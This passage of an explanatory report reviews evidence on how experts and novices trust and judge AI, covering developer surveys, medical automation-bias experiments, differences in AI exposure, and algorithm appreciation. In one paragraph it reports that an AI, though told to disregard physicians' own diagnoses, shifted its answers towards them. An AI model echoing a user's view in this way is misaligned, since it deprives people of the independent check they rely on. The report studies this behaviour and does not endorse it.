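The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks, and some of them might have said in 2025 that they distrusted it. Trust may well have risen, since the models improved a great deal, but these two percentages can't show by how much. The overall figures also don't show whether the most experienced developers are still the most distrustful.

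The survey also doesn't represent all programmers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list. People who have replaced the site with a chatbot are probably less likely to see the survey, and they may trust AI more than those who still visit. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents in 2026 contributed to the results on trust.

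Self-selection also complicates comparisons among respondents, because people who trust AI are more likely to use it every day. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily AI users viewed it favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. In a separate poll, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 47% of weekly users said a lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Daily use may also teach people to trust AI.

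Even if experienced developers distrust AI more, they are not necessarily better at finding its mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI-written functions contain a bug. A suspicious developer rewrites 40 of them on a vague feeling and happens to catch 4 of the bugs. A more trusting colleague tests each function and rejects 12, including 8 with bugs. The suspicious developer rewrites 40% of the buggy functions and 40% of the good ones, so she has shown no ability to tell them apart. Her colleague catches twice as many bugs and wrongly rejects only 4 good functions, compared with her 36.

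Experienced developers may also distrust AI because they give it harder work. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI sped up writing a very basic web server by 56%, whereas the developers in their own trial worked on very large projects with strict standards. If so, a veteran and a beginner could both be right about how well the same tool works for them, and the veteran's lower opinion would be little evidence of how well she spots bugs.

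Many developers seem to use AI where they can check its output. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Trusting AI only when its output is easy to verify is sensible, but developers have to know what to check. The participant in Perry and colleagues' study who tested his message-signing code still ended up with insecure code.

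## Does expertise protect people from following wrong AI advice?

Expertise partly protects people. In most experiments, doctors who know a task well follow wrong AI advice less often than novices or junior colleagues do, but many still follow it. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can take a case with a known diagnosis and attach a wrong suggestion to it.

### How do researchers measure automation bias?

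In the clearest design, a person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and may then change the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. In the 171 cases where a physician started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, physicians switched to it 64% of the time. In the 48 cases where a physician started with the right answer and the AI offered a wrong one, physicians kept their own answer 65% of the time. Someone who always followed the AI would have switched in every one of these cases.

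If an AI is seldom wrong, the overall rate of harm can be low even when experts follow a good share of its errors. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI diagnosis in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so its errors misled the pathologists about 10% of the time.

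*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 AI-supported judgements, the experts changed their verdict to match the AI's only 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. The paper's reported rate of 7% is those 38 changes as a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI's advice was right.

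Some experiments don't measure how accurate people are without AI advice. They compare people's accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. This difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, so it can make the harm look larger than it is.

### What happened when lay people and doctors got the same kinds of advice?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested lay people and doctors in separate experiments. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

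In the lay experiment, 623 people with no medical background each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They judged each photograph both with and without a prediction from an AI model. The researchers chose the photographs so that the prediction was right for ten and wrong for two.

They also randomly varied what came with the prediction. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the model, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images.

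| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's explanations made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful. An explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for a prediction alone. Explanations still gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. With these effects, explanations would do better than predictions alone for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, although they might notice its errors and trust it less.

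The loss from wrong explanations also looks worse than it is, because unaided accuracy averaged 69.7%, which left about 30 points to gain from right advice and about 70 to lose from wrong advice. If unaided accuracy was similar on the images shown with right and with wrong advice, right explanations produced roughly 44% of the possible gain and wrong ones 30% of the possible loss. Lay people were easy to mislead, but they seem to have had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

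The explanations rarely described features that were not there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the LLM's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A lay reader can see that the description fits the picture without knowing how much weight to give the asymmetry. Lay readers face a similar difficulty with the fluent medical answers they rated highly in Shekar and colleagues' study.

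Xu and colleagues gave doctors a harder task. They asked 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, to look at photographs of skin conditions and type in up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever form the advice took.

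In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Xu attributes the contrast to how people use an explanation. He argues that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, and it would also explain why LLM explanations raised the physicians' accuracy less than predictions alone did (17.7 points against 25.8), though that difference was not statistically significant.

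### Were the physicians really harder to mislead?

The physicians got so few diagnoses right on their own that wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy. If they were right 11.5% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points. Lay people lost 14.6 points from a bare prediction. So even if the physicians had abandoned every right answer, they would still have looked more resistant than the lay people.

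The physicians saw about 380 cases with wrong advice, or about 2.5 each. At an initial accuracy of 11.5%, they would have started with the right answer in only about 44 of those cases. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would also have followed bad advice, but her accuracy would not have changed. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

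The physicians also made limited use of good advice. A physician who always put the AI's suggestion first would have been right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' own first choices were right only about 33% of the time. People who give little weight to any advice will seldom follow bad advice, whether or not they can recognise it. Still, the AI did influence the physicians, since the right diagnosis appeared somewhere in their three answers about 60% of the time with its help, up from 16% without it.

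Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same cases as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on cases that the AI got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 13 points. People with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

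The student comparison is better evidence than the contrast with lay people, but the "deferential" label partly measures skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of correctly diagnosing any given case. If the AI gets two cases wrong, she has a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing both and being counted as deferential. A student who knows less dermatology is even more likely to miss both. The same flaw weakens the finding that deferential participants performed worst without AI, since people who do badly alone are more likely to receive the label.

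Xu and colleagues' study is therefore strong evidence that an LLM's explanations sway lay people and much weaker evidence that physicians resist them.

### Do experienced specialists resist better than junior ones?

In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues reported that faulty AI could mislead clinicians of every experience level, including experts, when they diagnosed skin cancer.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found the same for chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

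Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better. Radiologists were still somewhat harder to mislead, as 28% of them misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other physicians. The study didn't test anyone without advice, so some of these physicians might have misdiagnosed the cases anyway.

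The radiologists were better at recognising bad advice than at resisting it. They lowered their ratings for inaccurate advice much more than the other physicians did. They also rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no difference to their diagnoses. A specialist's low opinion of AI may therefore do little to protect her from its mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists at three levels of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

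In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison among 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were more advanced and had completed a breast-imaging rotation. The residents read 15 written breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next.

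| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman: early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Dusunceli Atman: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

In both studies, people with more training were better at resisting wrong AI advice, but the advanced residents resisted it in their study while very experienced radiologists in the other did not. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The residents read a description of what the images showed instead of interpreting the images themselves. The wrong risk estimates were also far from the right ones, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The advanced residents noticed the errors. Their median confidence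 in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for early residents.

Neither experiment shows how often doctors follow wrong advice in practice. Sánchez points out that the suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and that no patient would suffer from a mistake made in the study.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a real product in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). They examined each scan once with the AI's findings and once without, at least four weeks apart. The table shows how often they were certain there was no aneurysm where the AI had falsely flagged one.

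| Readers | Without AI | With AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced residents | 63% | 23% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

Each row covers only three readers, but the same people judged the same spots with and without the wrong advice, which isolates its effect. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

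Other studies suggest that the people who benefit most from good advice are often also harmed most by bad advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%, while radiologists' improvement of 3.4% was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* also argues that the benefits and risks fall mainly on junior doctors. But emergency medicine specialists in that study also benefited greatly in subtle cases, so experienced doctors may need help too.

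Years of experience are only a rough guide to who benefits from AI and who follows its wrong advice. In a 2024 study of 140 radiologists, Yu and colleagues found that experience did not reliably predict whom AI would help. Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that years of experience did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice within either group of physicians they studied. A radiologist can practise for twenty years without seeing many brain aneurysms, but the neuroradiologists whom Kim and colleagues tested had experience with the exact task they were given.

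Even specialists may be less careful when an AI finds nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. The study was small and included an unusually high proportion of AI errors, but it suggests that specialists need to guard against an AI's misses as well as its false alarms.

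### Do doctors follow wrong advice from an LLM?

An LLM can give reasons for its diagnosis, which might help a doctor catch its mistakes or might make those mistakes more convincing. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

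Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively.

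If the score weights all cases equally and the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so some of that difference could come from physicians not getting good advice, rather than being led away from an answer they would otherwise have reached. All the physicians had also taken AI training, so the trial shows that the course did not prevent the problem, but not whether it reduced it.

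Chanda and colleagues partly answer this question because they recorded each physician's answer before showing them the AI's. Their AI system also displayed passages from guidelines and textbooks as evidence. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then decided whether to change their own. Overall, the system raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians' resistance to wrong answers depended heavily on those ratings. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They did not reliably notice when a passage discussed the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the answer was correct.

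These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked convincing. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so their ratings may partly reflect how persuasive they already found that answer. Still, in 15 cases, doctors working in their own field abandoned the right answer they had just given for a wrong one that appeared to have a source.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

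### When does expertise protect?

Expertise best protects people from wrong AI advice when they know the specific task, form their own view before seeing the advice, and have time to check it. The evidence is strongest for task knowledge. Radiologists resisted bad advice on X-rays better than other physicians did, as did residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation compared with those who had not. False alarms on brain scans did not sway neuroradiologists. A medical degree or a long career protects people less reliably.

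Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice probably helps, though it is unclear how much. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to see the advice before answering and others to answer first. When the advice came with an LLM's explanation, seeing it first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. Random assignment makes differences in skill a less likely explanation. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The order did not significantly affect either group's overall accuracy.

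A trial that planted no errors found some advantage in showing physicians the AI's analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

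The two results are compatible. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored nearly 90% on its own, so physicians who relied on it usually benefited. Answering before seeing the AI's advice matters most in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide a benefit in those few. The physicians who trusted a misleading citation had also answered first, so doing so isn't enough by itself. It also isn't always necessary, since the neuroradiologists looked at the AI's findings before the scans and still dismissed the false alarms.

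There is less evidence about time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change the rate of automation bias, which stayed at about 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. Ma and colleagues' study of data-science students offers some indirect evidence that time matters, since technical experience helped mainly when the students had plenty of time.

People need more time when advice is harder to check. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has improved doctors' performance more clearly in breast screening and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look again at a spot the AI has marked, but a physician who wants to check a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning she would have done without the AI. Sánchez found no trial that has tested this hypothesis.

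A physician who answers first can also lose the benefit of an independent second opinion if she shows her answer to the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's answers, but its answers still shifted towards them. A physician who wants the AI to catch her mistakes would do better to write down her diagnosis and leave it out of the prompt.

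## Do experts and novices use the same AI?

Many of the experiments described so far gave experts and novices the same AI output, so the difference in their verdicts had to come from the people. In everyday life, a lawyer and her client may use different models and ask them different questions, so they could disagree about AI and both be right about what they have seen. Some disagreement therefore comes from exposure (the AI performance a person has seen) rather than judgement (how well the person assesses it). In the formula for perceived error, exposure changes the true error rate e, while judgement changes the detection and false alarm rates.

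### Which model, and when?

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote on X that there was a growing gap in people's understanding of AI capability. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reported the post as part of a wider split between "power users" and doubters. In Karpathy's account, many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2025 and still judged AI by it. Others paid for the strongest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, used them professionally in programming, mathematics or research, and had watched an agent do days of programming work. Karpathy thought the two groups misunderstood each other because they were describing different products, a free one that did fumble easy questions and an expensive one that could restructure a whole codebase.

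The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted the post on his blog, pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model was among the weakest available, though people might expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest.

Karpathy also argued that progress had been largest where a computer can check the results. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Programming is easy to reward reliably because code either passes its tests or fails them, whereas an essay or a piece of advice is harder to score. AI companies also have a reason to concentrate on programming because businesses pay well for it. If he is right, someone could pay for the best model, use it for searches and emails, and honestly report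 that little had changed.

This part of the argument is plausible, but casual users' impressions are poor evidence for it, because people who miss most errors hardly notice when errors become rarer.

Few people pay for the strongest models. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* cites OpenAI's figures of more than 50 million subscribers among ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly 6%. People also choose different models for different work. Anthropic (2026) found that people used Opus, then its most capable widely available class of model, for 34% of tasks typical of software developers and 12% of those typical of tutors.

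The gap between free and paid versions changes from month to month. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), free users got GPT-5.6 Luna in August, while subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, and OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default. By October, Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026) reported that all ChatGPT users had GPT-6. Free users in December 2026 therefore have a far better model than the one Karpathy had in mind, but someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2025 has seen none of the improvement.

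Karpathy's two groups are not the same as experts and novices. A cardiologist who tried a free chatbot once in 2025 belongs with the casual users, even if she judged its answers about cardiology well. Programming is unusual because the people who know it best also tend to have the best AI tools for it, so their enthusiasm could come from their expertise or from the tools. Karpathy's informal observation can't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in exposure to AI.

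### Do experts ask harder questions?

Two people can use the same model, judge every answer correctly and still see very different error rates. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple tax questions right and 70% of hard ones. A novice who asks simple questions 90% of the time will see it succeed 92.5% of the time, while a tax adviser who asks hard questions 80% of the time will see it succeed 75% of the time. The adviser sees errors more than three times as often.

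Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Experts who bring a chatbot the problems they can't quickly solve themselves will therefore tend to see more of its failures.

Some of a model's strengths can also show up only on hard questions. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* analysed votes from a website where people compare models' answers, using data from December 2025. In the general rankings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On the hardest questions from expert users, Claude scored 1545 and Grok scored 1440. By the standard formula for such ratings, Grok would win about 51% of direct comparisons in the general rankings, while Claude would win about 65% on the hardest expert questions. GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower with experts than with general users.

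LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. But the expert users both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the questions alone could explain the result. The ratings also compare models only with one another, so they can't show whether experts thought less of AI in general.

### Does it matter how people ask?

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user tells it, and a novice may not know what to mention. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked what kind of care each situation called for, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted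 website.

When given the full descriptions directly by the researchers, the LLMs named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

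The transcripts show where the LLMs' knowledge got lost.

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second reflects exposure, since participants got worse output than the LLMs could produce. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important information. The further drop to the third row has more to do with judgement. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out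 the right suggestions.

Luck also affected the advice people got. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The study did not compare the public with doctors, so it can't show how much better a doctor would have done with the same chatbot. It also dates from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three LLMs. Newer models might ask better questions, but Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues give some reason for doubt in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). In July 2026 they sent three newer models vague opening messages from four imaginary patients. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

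One of these patients wrote that he was throwing up and that it might be food poisoning. He later said he took insulin for diabetes and had skipped a dose, which can be an emergency. None of the three models had used its first reply to ask about long-term illnesses or medicines. A doctor with the same symptoms would probably have mentioned the diabetes at once. When Hua and colleagues told the models to ask the most urgent questions before advising, the early advice disappeared from all 12 first replies. The study covered only four cases, so it shows that the problem still exists but not how common it is.

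The way a person writes may also affect how sophisticated the answer is. Anthropic's January report found that the education level of Claude's responses tended to match that of the user's message. This could simply mean that advanced questions need advanced answers. But a patient who asks a question in everyday words may also get a simpler answer than a specialist who asks the same question in technical terms.

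### Why might skilled users see more failures?

People who use AI better don't necessarily have fewer failures. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They used LLMs to label each conversation for signs of failure, task complexity and the user's fluency with AI. They counted a failure as visible if the user showed that something had gone wrong, for example by correcting the chatbot, and as invisible if the conversation seemed to end well but the user hadn't got what they needed.

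| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any sign of failure | 64% | 24% |
| Conversations with only visible failure | about 38% | about 3% |
| Conversations with only invisible failure | about 14% | about 21% |
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The middle two rows are derived from the shares of failures that Potts and Sudhof report. These figures imply that the most fluent users had visible failures more than ten times as often as the least fluent, but fewer failures that went unnoticed. Fluent users took on harder tasks, refined their requests and pushed back when an answer was wrong, which often saved part of the work. After controlling for complexity and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof found that greater fluency predicted more success.

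A skilled user could therefore complain about AI more often than a beginner and still get more out of it, so the number of complaints would be a misleading measure of how useful either of them finds it.

Fluency and visible failure are linked partly by definition, though, because the study labelled fluency using behaviour such as questioning and refining the chatbot's answers, which also makes failures visible. The study also measured a form of AI experience, not domain expertise, so it doesn't show that a physician would behave like a fluent user when asking about medicine.

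Anthropic's data suggest that practice may help. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often among people doing the same kind of task. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. Anthropic also notes that people who got poor results may have left before six months, which would make the remaining users look more skilled.

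### Does it matter what people expect?

What people hear about a model before they use it can affect what they think of it afterwards. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 162 people in the United States each worked with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant first read a page introducing the model. A third of the pages described it accurately, a third presented it as a stronger model, and a third as a weaker one. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

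Before starting, people led to expect a stronger model than the one they would use rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those led to expect a weaker one. The gap was smaller after three tasks, but it remained. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the description they were given had no significant effect on it. Frequent chatbot users were as easily swayed by the description as infrequent users.

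The description did change how people worked. On the acronym task, those who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, and submitted wording closer to the model's own. Because the model's answers depend on what people ask, expectations can affect which answers they see as well as how they judge them.

Morabito and colleagues also found that the quality of a participant's work did not predict how her opinion of the model changed, but her sense that it had met her expectations did. This does not necessarily mean that participants judged quality poorly, since even a perfect judge who expected excellent work and got it would have no reason to change her mind. The measure of quality was also rough. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30, about the same as between two humans).

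The experiment did not measure domain expertise, but experts and novices may well start with different expectations. A programmer whose colleagues praise a new agent and a retiree who has seen videos of chatbots failing could use the same model for an afternoon and rate it differently.

### How could a study separate exposure from judgement?

To isolate judgement, a study has to show the same saved outputs to raters with several levels of expertise, without revealing the source. Using the same outputs removes differences in model version, questions and prompting skill. Hiding the source removes the effect of the model's reputation, but only if raters can't recognise the model by its style. In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, the doctors nearly always recognised it.

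Afolabi and colleagues came close to this design when they showed the same unlabelled answers to physicians, who distinguished between the three models, and to lay people, who barely did. But they compared only two levels of expertise and deliberately excluded medical students as neither expert nor lay. A study of how judgement develops should include those students. It would also need answers that independent specialists had checked, so that a physician's objection could be classed as a correct detection or a false alarm.

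To measure exposure as well, researchers could have experts and novices each put their own questions to the same model about the same problems, and then have both groups rate all the answers. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Share of answers rated acceptable | By experts | By novices |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to experts' questions | 80% | 95% |
| Answers to novices' questions | 60% | 93% |

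By the experts' standard, novices got much worse answers than experts did, but the novices hardly noticed. The two groups' approval rates for the answers to novices' questions were 33 points apart. Outside the study, each group would see only the answers to its own questions, so experts would approve of 80% and novices of 93%, and the 13-point gap would make the two groups look fairly close.

The researchers would also have to record domain expertise and AI experience separately. Otherwise, if programmers who use agents every day differed from beginners, either their expertise or their experience with AI could be the reason, and the study would have the same ambiguity as Karpathy's comparison.

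## Do experts underrate AI in their own field?

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve in their own field. There is less evidence that they make the separate mistake of underrating the AI they already have. In 2024, for example, a mathematician could correctly say that the best models solved about 2% of one set of hard problems, yet greatly overestimate how long the rest would stay unsolved.

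Under the formula for perceived error, false alarms can make even a very good system look unreliable, which is one reason to expect experts to underrate current systems. But the evidence on how real professionals treat AI is mixed.

### Do professionals give an algorithm's advice too little weight?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 lay people. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They also estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that the UK would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an algorithm and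 others that it came from people.

The researchers measured how much weight each person gave the advice:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 20% and settles on 34% has moved 6 of a possible 20 points, so they gave the advice a weight of 30%. People usually give advice from others roughly that much weight. The lay participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave it a weight of less than 30% whichever label it had.

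The professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's, and about as accurate when it was labeled as a person's. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the algorithm's advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because some of the advice was poor. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, and a person who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.5. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on the UK, but 1.55 on cyber sanctions, because it gave a 12% chance to an event that happened. A person who copied the advice would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The professionals may simply have made worse forecasts to begin with.

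The experiment also shows less about experts in their own field than its summary suggests. Its tasks included guessing weights and forecasting car sales, which are not national security work, and the main analysis of how people used advice pooled all four tasks. The "algorithm" was an average of human estimates, so the result shows how people react to a label and may not apply to an LLM that explains its answers.

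Lay people also underused the algorithm. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on 314 people's estimates. Adopting its answer outright would have been the best policy, but participants gave it an average weight of only 34%.

### Do professionals mark work down because an AI made it?

Many experiments have found that people like the same work less when they think an AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, summarises several. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people trusted content less after learning that AI had been involved. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labelled "AI-generated".

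An AI label doesn't always lower ratings. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as written by a human, written by an AI, or with no author named. The label made no reliable difference to average ratings. But when the story was labelled as AI-written, people who already liked AI were more willing to recommend the story.

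These experiments are mostly evidence about the general public. The most relevant evidence about professionals comes from two medical studies already described. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians may have rated AI answers lower because they knew the source. In Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label didn't change their diagnoses. Professionals may therefore rate AI work lower without relying on it any less.

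If experts rate answers lower when they are labeled as AI, that would also explain why experts can seem hostile to AI in surveys but favor its answers in blind tests, as the law professors did when they preferred LLMs' answers to their colleagues'. But the results could differ even if labels had no effect, because a blind test compares particular answers, while a survey usually asks about AI in general.

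### When did biologists expect AI to match virologists?

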